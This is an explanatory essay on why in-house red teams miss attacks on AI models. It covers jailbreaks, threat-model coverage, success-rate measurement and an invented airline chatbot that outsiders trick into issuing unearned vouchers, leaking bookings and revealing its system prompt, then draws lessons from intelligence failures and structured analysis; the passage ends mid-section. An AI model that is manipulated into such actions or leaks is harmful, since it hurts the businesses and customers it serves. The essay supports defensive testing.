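# Why In-House Testers Miss Attacks on Their Own AI Models, and What Corrects It

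## In-house testing of AI models and the ways it can miss an attack

A red team is a group that attacks a system, or argues against a judgment, so that its owner can learn its weaknesses. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft employ red teams to attack their own products before and after release. These in-house testers try to make a model do things its developer wants to prevent, such as helping with a weapon, writing abuse or giving out private data. The developer can then try to fix the flaws they find. Outside testers who do similar work include contractors, government institutes, academics, bounty hunters who are paid for each flaw they report, and members of the public.

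In-house testing catches many flaws but also misses many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from carrying out even well-known and overtly harmful requests. It also warns that a red team's failure to find flaws does not show that the risk is low, because flaws often escape testers, especially those with little access or few resources.

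When an outsider breaks a model that in-house testers had passed, it is sometimes because the testers could not think like the outsider, but there can also be causes unrelated to how the testers think.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and the US military was using the phrase "red team" by the 1960s. The National Security Agency applied the method to computers in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US defence and intelligence agencies also set up red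 teams that challenged accepted judgments instead of breaking into systems.

AI developers took the term "red teaming" from computer security. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, but few people in AI knew the phrase until after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), the field still largely thinks of the work in the adversarial terms it inherited. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming began as a way to question a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out, and they regret that AI companies mostly test something they have already built. A team that receives a finished model and a list of forbidden outputs is not assigned to question whether the list is right.

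### What the team does

The make-up of testing teams varies widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises from public reports, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some developers picked specialists in fields such as national security, medicine and law, from inside and outside the company. Others recruited crowdworkers or conference visitors, or used language models to attack other language models. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so the difficult kinds may have gone untested.

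A test starts with a threat model, which is the list, written or merely assumed, of the attackers, aims, methods and settings that the test covers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) phrases the question a threat model answers as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff generally make the first choice of what to test, because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then narrow or widen it. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 leaned towards disinformation and bias.

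*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation in which Microsoft's testers found that a model that accepts both pictures and text was much easier to break with pictures than with text. A threat model that listed only typed requests would have left out attacks that use pictures.

What testers can access depends on when they test. Early on, they may get a model without safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to prevent harmful use. These include training the model to refuse, filters (classifiers) that block dangerous requests or answers, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. By testing a model without safeguards, the developer learns what it can do, but not much about the product customers will use. Testers can cover the whole product once it is released, but by then users have it too. Bullwinkel and colleagues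 add that a model is usually one of several components, so a team that attacks only the model will probably miss weaknesses in the databases, filters and other software around it.

Testers record each finding in a standard format, usually with the input, the model's output, the category of harm and a severity rating. At Microsoft, the red team's work ends there, and the team responsible for each product develops the fix. Developers publish a selection of the findings, typically in a system card, a document that describes a model's testing and limits.

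Large developers now combine several kinds of testing. The *Safety overview* (2026) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, lists attacks by in-house and outside testers, repeat tests of attacks found in earlier rounds, and new rounds with automated attackers (programs that generate and refine attacks). Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5.

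### Jailbreaks and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak may unlock only a single answer, while a universal one works across many requests. Developers care much more about universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic said that no tester had yet found one for Fable 5. The company has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic published the scale as an early draft because, as it acknowledged, no agreed one existed.

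The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that someone judged successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only under two conditions. First, the rates must estimate the same quantity, which requires the testers to settle what counts as success, which harmful requests they are sampling and what the attacker may do. Second, the method of judging must measure that quantity. They liken careless use of these rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

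Two teams can accurately report very different success rates for the same attack if they try each request a different number of times. If an attack works once in a hundred tries, a team that tries each request once will record a rate of about 1%. A team that tries each request a hundred times, and counts it as a success if any try works, will record about 63%, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63 when the tries are independent.

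The rate also measures only the attacks included in the test. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how well Astra resists attacks that nobody thought to include.

### No agreed method

Computer security has settled procedures for red-teaming, with standard stages and report formats, but AI has no equivalent, according to a comparison of the two fields cited in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) acknowledged that no best practices existed for AI red-teaming (CSET, 2025). CSET's account also suggests that blind spots arise because a company's prediction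 of what its model might do in the world determines who joins the team and what they try.

Little had changed by late 2026. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions to testers differed along thirteen dimensions, including length and whether they define harm. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may give testers almost completely different instructions.

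The team then tested whether the instructions given to an attacker affect how often attacks succeed. They took five real sets of instructions, rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and those with explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Since the attacker was a program, the size of these effects may not be the same for people. The broader point, which Feffer and colleagues put as "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery," does not depend on the simulation.

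Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. Its findings vary with the people on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. Existing guidelines aim to address some of these problems.

### Four reasons an attack survives

In an invented example, a developer builds a customer-service model for an airline. The model answers passengers in a chat window, looks up bookings and can issue travel vouchers. Six in-house testers have three weeks to test it. Their threat model covers only a hostile customer who types in English and tries to make the model write something offensive or disclose another passenger's booking. A month after launch, outsiders have broken it in four ways.

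**Coverage** is how much of what could go wrong the threat model includes. One customer has been collecting vouchers he has no right to, which nobody had imagined. The conversations were polite throughout because the harm was in what the model did, and the testers had checked only what it wrote. Three more weeks of testing from the same list would have gone to the same two aims. This gap is realistic for agents, which are models that act through other software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can pass a test for harmful text while failing a test for harmful actions.

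**Search** is how thoroughly testers look for failures inside the threat model. Suppose another customer has obtained a stranger's booking, a failure the testers had imagined and tried 400 times to produce without success. They may have been unlucky. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, 400 independent attempts would all fail about 67% of the time (0.999^400 ≈ 0.67). Or the attempts may have been so similar that the six testers would not have hit on the right kind in 4,000. A class of attack that a team is systematically unlikely to find is called a blind spot. Extra hours of testing are a good remedy for bad luck but do little about a blind spot.

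**Reporting.** The model has insulted several passengers. A tester had produced the same insults in the second week and written them up, but the product manager closed the entry to meet a launch date. Real evidence on this point is suggestive at best. All six exercises in the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made repairs, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to judge whether they worked. The survey also raises the possibility that in-house teams may never recommend a step as drastic as blocking a release, because they have conflicting interests. Outside teams may be more willing to recommend it, but they usually lack the power to make it happen.

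Developers sometimes know about an attack before release and accept the risk. Suppose passengers are sharing the system prompt of an airline's model, the standing instructions that the airline wrote for it. The testers had already found this leak, but the developer accepted it because the text held no secrets and a stricter filter would have turned away genuine customers. Anthropic takes the same view of its own system prompts, which it publishes, and it has listed the kinds of cybersecurity request that Fable 5's filters deliberately let through. It also holds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, so an outsider who demonstrates a narrow one may not have found anything unexpected. The developer may still have been wrong to accept the risk, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

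In all four cases, outsiders see the same thing, a picture someone posted of a model misbehaving. Someone with the developer's files could tell the cases apart, but companies publish little of that material.

| Why the attack survived | What the developer's files would contain | What might have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No trace of the attack in the threat model or the test logs | A person with a different idea of who attacks and why |
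| Search | The aim in the threat model, and failed attempts in the logs | More attempts, or attempts of another kind |
| Reporting | A successful attempt, and no repair | Different incentives for testers or for those who receive their findings |
| Acceptance | A finding, and a decision to release anyway | A different judgment of cost and risk |

Only failures of coverage and search can result from limits in how testers think, and a failure of search may equally result from a lack of time. So the number of successful outside attacks is, by itself, weak evidence about how testers think.

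### Three habits of thought

A mindset is a settled set of assumptions that a person uses to interpret new evidence. Nobody can work without one, and people rarely notice their own. The airline's testers assumed that harm meant harmful text, so they passed every polite conversation, even if a voucher had gone to the wrong person.

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an adversary reasons, values and acts as one would oneself. A tester who attacks only in English, and only as a skilled programmer would, defends the model only against people like himself. There are signs of something like this across the field. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing processes remain confined to English. Academic researchers have concentrated on attacks computed from a model's internal workings, while real attackers mostly use simpler means. Bullwinkel and colleagues found in their own operations that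 basic techniques often work as well or better. Mirror-imaging would produce both patterns, but a shortage of testers who speak other languages could also explain the first, and an academic preference for technically demanding work could explain the second.

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" to describe how members of a cohesive group drift toward agreement and appraise ideas less critically. They keep their doubts to themselves or talk one another out of them. In a red team, this might happen after two weeks of failed attacks have convinced everyone that a new filter works. If one tester then gets a strange reply from the model, her colleagues might dismiss it as a glitch, and she might not investigate it.

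A tester working alone can't fall into groupthink but can still mirror-image, by assuming that attackers think the same way. A newcomer who spoke up might have persuaded the group to look into the strange reply. But if the newcomer is another English-speaking programmer, attacks that no programmer would think of remain as hard to find as before.

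## Case histories: intelligence failures and the offices created to dissent

Intelligence agencies have worried about mirror-imaging and groupthink for decades, largely because governments order an inquiry when an agency fails to foresee something important. An analyst estimating what a foreign government will do, much like a tester imagining an attacker, has to guess at the choices of people they cannot question, usually with little direct evidence. Inquiries into three American failures, over missiles in Cuba, nuclear tests in India and weapons in Iraq, recorded what analysts believed and why. The United States and Israel also set up groups whose job was to disagree with the official view, and some of what happened to those groups is on record.

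### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies approved an estimate of Soviet intentions, drafted by the CIA's Office of National Estimates under Sherman Kent. The drafters concluded that the Soviet Union was mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They agreed that placing medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base was more likely and that either step would depart from Soviet practice. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

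Kent explained the reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), which the CIA originally classified as secret. Nobody had reported a Soviet decision to send missiles, so the analysts looked for indirect signs. The weapons that had arrived were suited to air and coastal defence. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. A Communist Cuba outraged Americans, and the Soviets surely knew it, so a missile base might provoke the attack that the arms were meant to prevent.

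The weak step was the assumption that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, saw the risk as the analysts did. Khrushchev feared an American invasion, but he calculated that once the missiles were working, the United States would not dare to act. Kent admitted that his staff had not considered that the Soviets might see missiles as a stronger deterrent. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, re-examined the case for the CIA's journal and found no indication that anyone had tested the assumption. Smith wrote that the estimate portrayed the Soviet leader as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". He thinks that if the analysts had deliberately checked the assumption, they would have asked how well Moscow understood American feeling, though he is unsure whether this would have changed their view of Khrushchev.

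Kent denied that his analysts had ignored evidence. Observers on the ground supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months to 14 October. The CIA's inspector general picked out eight that could be connected with offensive missiles, and Kent thought that two or three of those should have made people stop and think. None had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. Kent's explanation was that he and his colleagues "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

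That is close to an admission of mirror-imaging, a charge Kent found insulting. He compared critics who told him to see the world through Soviet eyes to people who tell pastry cooks about flour. His experts had spent their careers trying to see it that way. But when an action looked suicidal to them, they assumed it would look suicidal in Moscow too. A tester does something similar when she leaves out an attack because she thinks no sensible attacker would bother with it.

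Kent also had no faith in red teams. He described an intelligence service that had its own officers and some former Communists play the Kremlin's staff. They soon produced faultless Marxist solutions, which he thought no real Soviet leader would have looked at. The former Communists knew the doctrine but not how the few men in charge would decide.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, was the senior official who foresaw the missiles. On 10 August he told a group from the National Security Council that the Soviets would take the risk. He kept to this view even though Kent and the CIA's head of intelligence analysis disagreed and the first photographs showed no missiles. His dissent did not change the estimate. According to Smith, some participants later recalled that McCone had not argued convincingly.

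The many rounds of review did not catch the error either. By Kent's account, a full estimate passed through at least eight stages, each with its own knowledgeable group, and this one went through them all. Extra reviewers add little protection if they reason from the same premise. Even the outside consultants who reviewed Kent's office had close ties to his board. In CIA's *Consultants Report on the Estimative Process*, an official feared that these ties had weakened the consultants' study, including its annex on preconceived notions. The same official complained that the agency had been pressing Kent for months to bring in "new blood".

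People at the CIA have never agreed on how bad the mistake was. The CIA's collection of Kent's essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, counts it among the greatest blunders in the history of US estimates. Russell Jack Smith, who later headed the CIA's analysts, sided with Kent and did not consider it a failure of analysis.

### India, 1998

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and did not test another for 24 years. In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations at the Pokharan test site, and US diplomats appear to have persuaded the Indian government to stop. Early in 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, fought an election on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". It took office in March at the head of a coalition. On 11 May India began a series of nuclear tests, which surprised US intelligence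 agencies.

Analysts had known for decades that India could test a nuclear weapon, but they did not expect it to do so soon. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) includes a CIA paper of 13 April 1998 on the new government's problems, in which analysts barely mentioned nuclear weapons and saw no imminent change of policy. They had some reason for this, since India had pulled back from a test before. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) recounts that Indian leaders assured American officials that spring that they were conducting a full review of security policy and were unlikely to act hastily. The Indian leaders kept the plan to test within a small circle and took care to hide the preparations from satellites.

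The evidence on the other side included a public promise, which analysts discounted. They had assumed that fear of American economic sanctions would deter the new government. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who applied cognitive psychology to intelligence work, identified this failed assumption in *Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He also gives an earlier example from 1977, when analysts dismissed signs of a South African nuclear test site because they saw no enemy the country could use such a weapon on.

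George Tenet, then director of the CIA, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out within ten days what had gone wrong. At a press conference on 2 June, Jeremiah said that intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed that the BJP "would behave as we behave". They expected an Indian politician to drop a campaign promise once in office and faced with the consequences, as a Western politician might. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts on a country more systematically. He also wanted specialists in analytical method to help whenever an event such as a change of government made old expectations unreliable. Finally, he wanted people to draw a contrary conclusion from the same evidence for others to test.

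Jeremiah's diagnosis included more than mirror-imaging. Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task, a great many satellite pictures went unexamined, and the agencies coordinated poorly. India may also have learned from the American protest in 1995 what the satellites could see. When a reporter asked how much of this was an American failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal". His own team put ten analysts on the problem for about five days and pieced together signs that something might have been going on, but it had more people than the original effort and already knew that there had been a test.

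The case for outsiders is weaker here than Jeremiah's recommendation suggests. Best quotes a respected scholar of India who wrote in the May/June 1998 issue of *Foreign Affairs* that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". Jeremiah had spoken to several other governments, and they had not expected the tests either. An outside panel picked for its reputation might well have agreed with the CIA. Jeremiah did suggest including Indians and people who had lived in India for a long time, who would at least have based their expectations on different sources.

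Tenet accepted every recommendation, but US agencies had also failed to foresee India's first nuclear test. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, from the National Security Archive, includes an official post-mortem on that failure. Policymakers had given the subject low priority, and reporting on it fell off during the 20 months before the explosion. Yet in 1972 a State Department bureau had predicted that India could prepare a test without being detected. Richelson found the explanations of the two failures "strikingly similar". Best thought outside experts and contrarian analysis might help, but expected analysts' mindsets to remain a problem.

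### Iraq, 2002

In September 2002 several US senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes for their debate on whether to authorise war. Such estimates typically took three to six months, but officials began this one on 12 September and approved it on 1 October, borrowing much of the language from earlier papers. They skipped the usual peer review and the panel of outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it later said that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

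The analysts judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had been buying equipment that a nuclear programme could use, but all of it also had ordinary military or industrial uses, and no report indicated that it was meant for a suspect nuclear site. United Nations inspectors had left the country in December 1998, so the analysts had little fresh information from inside. They filled the gap by assuming that Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes in the past, was still doing so. On that assumption, a lack of evidence looked like successful concealment. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

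In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme had led the intelligence agencies into a "group-think dynamic" (CNN, 2004). Its staff had read more than 20,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 160 people. The committee found that analysts, collectors and managers had treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and had ignored or minimised contrary evidence. The presumption was so strong that they did not use the formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions. Committee members disagreed about whether analysts had been pressured to reach certain conclusions, which would be a problem of incentives rather than mindset.

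Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote at length about the failure, objected that "groupthink" was the wrong word. Janis's theory, which experiments have only partly supported, is about small groups that meet face to face. Many people in separate agencies produced the Iraq estimate, and some of them put their disagreement on particular points in writing. Foreign intelligence services that took no part in the meetings believed much the same thing. Jervis thought the belief was widespread because it was plausible, given Iraq's history and its obstruction of inspectors. He argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

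Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the Bush administration was prone to groupthink because it prized loyalty. He added that Democratic lawmakers and the media had also failed to challenge the basic assumptions about Iraq's weapons. The Brookings opinion article *Can The C.I.A. Really Be That Bad?* called the Senate committee's indictment "seriously unfair" and argued that the agencies' performance was far from superb but not as bad as the senators asserted.

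The choice of label affects the remedy. If loyalty silenced people who had doubts, the agencies could have asked for opinions in private or protected those who spoke up. If everybody had reasoned from the same history and reports, few people had doubts to voice, and a newcomer given the same material would probably have agreed with them.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s some American critics believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1975 members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked the CIA to let a separate group assess the threat. William Colby, then the director, refused because he did not see how a temporary group could do better than the intelligence agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the request in May 1976, against the advice of his top analysts.

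Sixteen outside experts, split into three teams, received the highly classified data that the agencies used. One team studied Soviet air defences and another the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, now usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategy and objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The CIA's analysts prepared the official estimate at the same time and had to debate it with the outsiders, who strongly influenced the final version. Someone leaked Team B's findings to the press soon after Jimmy Carter won the presidential election that November, and supporters of a large arms build-up used them for years.

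Pipes accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. He argued that its analysts assumed Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as Americans did, as a way to prevent war, while those leaders actually planned to fight and win a nuclear war. The political scientist Richard Betts later concluded that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Hardly anyone denied that Soviet military doctrine was offensive, but there was much evidence that the political leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war at almost any cost. Team B had compared American political aims with Soviet war plans.

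Many of Team B's specific claims turned out to be wrong. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. On submarine detection, where the US Navy withheld its data, the team insisted that the chance of advanced Soviet research was greater than zero, a claim too weak to be informative. Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on Soviet affairs, later examined the declassified papers and found that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections of the official estimates always exaggerated the danger. Pipes never accepted this verdict. The historian Derek Leebaert agreed that the report contained mistakes but thought that Russian sources had proved the team right on the key issues.

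The strongest complaint was about how the members were chosen. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, wrote that Pipes's panel consisted entirely of people who had made careers of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm. They were independent of the CIA but held similar opinions, so they tended to err in the same direction. Bush himself came to think that the method was open to manipulation. Outside testers of AI models can have the same weakness. If a developer recruits only biological weapons specialists, for example, it may hear nothing about how its model could be used for fraud.

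### Israel's Devil's Advocate unit

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli and American analysts had seen both armies mobilise but took this for an exercise or a defensive measure. They believed that Egypt would not fight until it had rebuilt its air force, which Israel had destroyed in 1967. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, encouraged this belief while planning to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles.

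*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher, collected recollections of the failure. The supervisor of the CIA's analysts on the Arab-Israeli military balance told Davis that the analysts had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for another, and then for a third, by which time the war had begun. The chairman of the committee that issued warnings to intelligence leaders twice called in the CIA's Middle East experts because he was worried. Both times he deferred to them because they had spent years on the region, while he covered the whole world.

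The more experts have invested in their knowledge of what normally happens, the harder they find it to accept signs of something abnormal. Davis calls this the "paradox of expertise." *Keeping an Open Mind* describes a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five failures to foresee a surprise attack. In all five, general beliefs about the enemy's intentions prevailed whenever reports of preparations contradicted them.

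A commission of inquiry led Israel to create a small unit in its military intelligence directorate to argue against the prevailing view. The colonel who runs it answers to the head of the directorate, not the head of the research department, whose work the unit criticises. The unit examines the department's assumptions and products, considers unlikely scenarios and writes opposing assessments. It can put its case to senior people, but they do not have to accept it.

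In 2008 the head of the devil's advocate unit said its contrary assessments had seldom been right. One exception, in which the unit argued against the worst case, concerned Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000. Official analysts predicted violent upheaval in the north, while the unit expected Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, to keep things quiet, which it mostly did until 2006.

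In September 2023 the unit's head repeatedly warned that Hamas might attack, writing to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. On 7 October Hamas and its allies attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The unit had used its direct access to the people in charge, but its warnings did not prevent the surprise.

Its earlier record may help to explain why. Suppose, in an invented example, that an office issues 50 dissents over several years and five prove right. A commander who ignored them all would have been correct 45 times, and might feel justified in ignoring the next. But suppose also that ignoring a correct warning costs 100 units of money, and that precautions which fully prevent that loss cost one unit each time. Acting on every dissent would then cost 50 units, and ignoring them all would cost 500. On these figures, it pays to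 act on any warning with more than a 1% chance of being right.

It is hard to keep people acting on warnings after the first dozen false alarms. Kent had objected to worst-case estimates, arguing that readers would either tire of false warnings and ignore the one that mattered, or be frightened into a bad decision.

### The CIA's Red Cell

CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted a small group inside the agency to challenge conventional views and imagine surprises that the regular analysts might miss. Like other CIA staff, its members had access to secret information. They wrote short, deliberately provocative papers for senior officials, who could ignore them. In 2010 WikiLeaks published one about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

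Very little is publicly known about whether these papers changed any decisions. The Red Cell was already about a year old when the agencies wrote the Iraq estimate, yet the Senate committee complained that mechanisms for challenging assumptions had gone unused. An office for dissent would be most useful on questions where everybody agrees, but creating one does not ensure that anyone brings it those questions.

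*Keeping an Open Mind* describes a practice in at least one part of the CIA, where three accomplished analysts from other branches reviewed each research report. They had no special knowledge of the subject, which Heuer thought made it easier for them to notice hidden assumptions. They were not assigned to disagree or chosen for their opinions, so the arrangement avoided the main fault of Team B. Heuer gives no figures on how often it improved a report.

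Heuer also thought a devil's advocate could be useful for security. If the head of an American facility abroad asks the staff whether its defences are adequate, they may well say yes, because they are responsible for those defences. Someone assigned to plan an attack on the building is free to find weaknesses that might embarrass colleagues. An in-house AI red team has the same freedom, at least formally. Experiments can test whether people told to disagree do it as well as people who really disagree. Heuer noted only that devil's advocacy had "a controversial history" in intelligence.

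### Hindsight and the missing successes

Everyone who investigated these failures already knew the outcome. Heuer reviewed experiments on the effect of knowing an outcome in a chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999). In one set, people read 150 words about a historical event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and estimated the likelihood of four possible outcomes. Some were given no information about the result, while others read an additional sentence presenting one of the four as the actual outcome.

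People who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among people told that the Gurkhas had won. Across six such experiments with 547 people, being told that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its apparent likelihood. It also changed which facts in the description people considered relevant. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result made little difference, and neither did warning them about the bias.

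In another experiment, 119 people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Three to six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. So an analyst who insists he half expected the missiles may be sincere, but his memory is poor evidence that he did. The subjects in these experiments were students. Heuer tried a small version with intelligence analysts, and the results tended to agree with the student experiments, though he admitted they were not clear-cut.

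The eight reports on Cuba show the effect of hindsight, since the inspector general found them among more than a thousand after the photographs had shown what to look for. An attack on an AI model can seem just as obvious once someone has published it. It may help investigators to ask, as CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence suggests, whether the opposite outcome would have been predictable from the information available. For example, Kent's reasoning would have looked thorough if Khrushchev had sent no missiles.

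Some inquiries reduced the problem by judging the analysts' work rather than the outcome. The Senate committee left open whether Iraq had the weapons, since the search was still going on. It asked whether the intelligence reports supported what the analysts had written, and found the judgments on ballistic missiles reasonable and most of the other main ones overstated or unsupported. Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* reproduces a CIA post-mortem on the Iranian revolution that took a similar approach. The post-mortem criticised analysts for not asking what it meant that unarmed crowds kept returning to the streets after soldiers had fired on them. It also acknowledged uncertainty, even with hindsight, about what would have happened if the Shah had ordered the army to shoot more people.

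Even a careful inquiry into a failure leaves out the successes. Kent's office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, and he claimed that hundreds had correctly predicted how a foreign government would behave, but no commission investigated those. Suppose analysts write 200 estimates, assume each time that the other government weighs risks as they would, and are right 190 times. Anyone who studies the ten failures will find this assumption, called mirror-imaging, in every one and may conclude that it caused them, even though it was also present in all 190 successes. Finding out whether mirror-imaging makes failures more likely would require comparing these estimates with others made without it.

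Davis thought that experts' mindsets were usually right because things usually continue as before. He also noticed that the public hears little about failures to foresee good news, such as the reunification of Germany. The record of dissenters is just as one-sided, because people remember McCone for being right about the missiles, but nobody keeps a list of the directors who overruled their analysts and were wrong.

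AI developers are better able to fill in the missing cases. Nobody can repeat the intelligence analysis of September 1962 with different analysts, but a developer can give the same model to two separate teams, record what each tries, and count the attacks that both teams find, that only one finds, and that both miss but an outsider later finds.

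## Experiments on analysts who use structured techniques

The failure over Iraq changed the rules for American analysts. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and required it to ensure that agencies carried out alternative, or "red-team", analysis of their own conclusions. In 2007 the new office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set common standards for analysts, including the routine use of structured analytic techniques. These are step-by-step procedures meant to expose the assumptions and alternatives in an analyst's reasoning. Britain and other allies adopted them too. The techniques remain in favour, and Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for combining them more closely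 with forecasting methods.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a review for RAND, lists mirror-imaging and groupthink among the errors that the techniques are meant to reduce. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts write down their assumptions and question each one. Kent's staff might have written down that Khrushchev saw the risks in Cuba as they did. Analysts who use indicators list in advance the signs that would show a situation is changing. Such a list would have made it harder for the CIA's analysts to keep waiting for one more sign in 1973.

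Agencies adopted the techniques mostly because arguments like these sounded right. Heuer, who invented the best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically. Most experiments since then have tested ACH.

### How ACH works

Heuer became interested in analytical method through the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector who some American officials believed was a plant. He concluded that the agencies had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for the events that made Nosenko look suspicious. ACH is meant to prevent this kind of confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest.

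The method has eight steps. First, the analyst lists all the possible hypotheses, and second, the significant evidence. Third, she draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent they are, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She rates each piece of evidence against every hypothesis before moving to the next piece. Fourth, she removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. Fifth, she adds up the negative ratings in each column, and the hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely. In the last three steps, she checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, reports her conclusions, and lists future events that would support or undermine them.

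The fifth step is the controversial one, because it ignores all the evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, illustrate the problem with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 |
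| Fifth | −2 | −1 |
| **ACH score (negative ratings only)** | **−2** | **−1** |
| Sum of all ratings | 6 | 0 |

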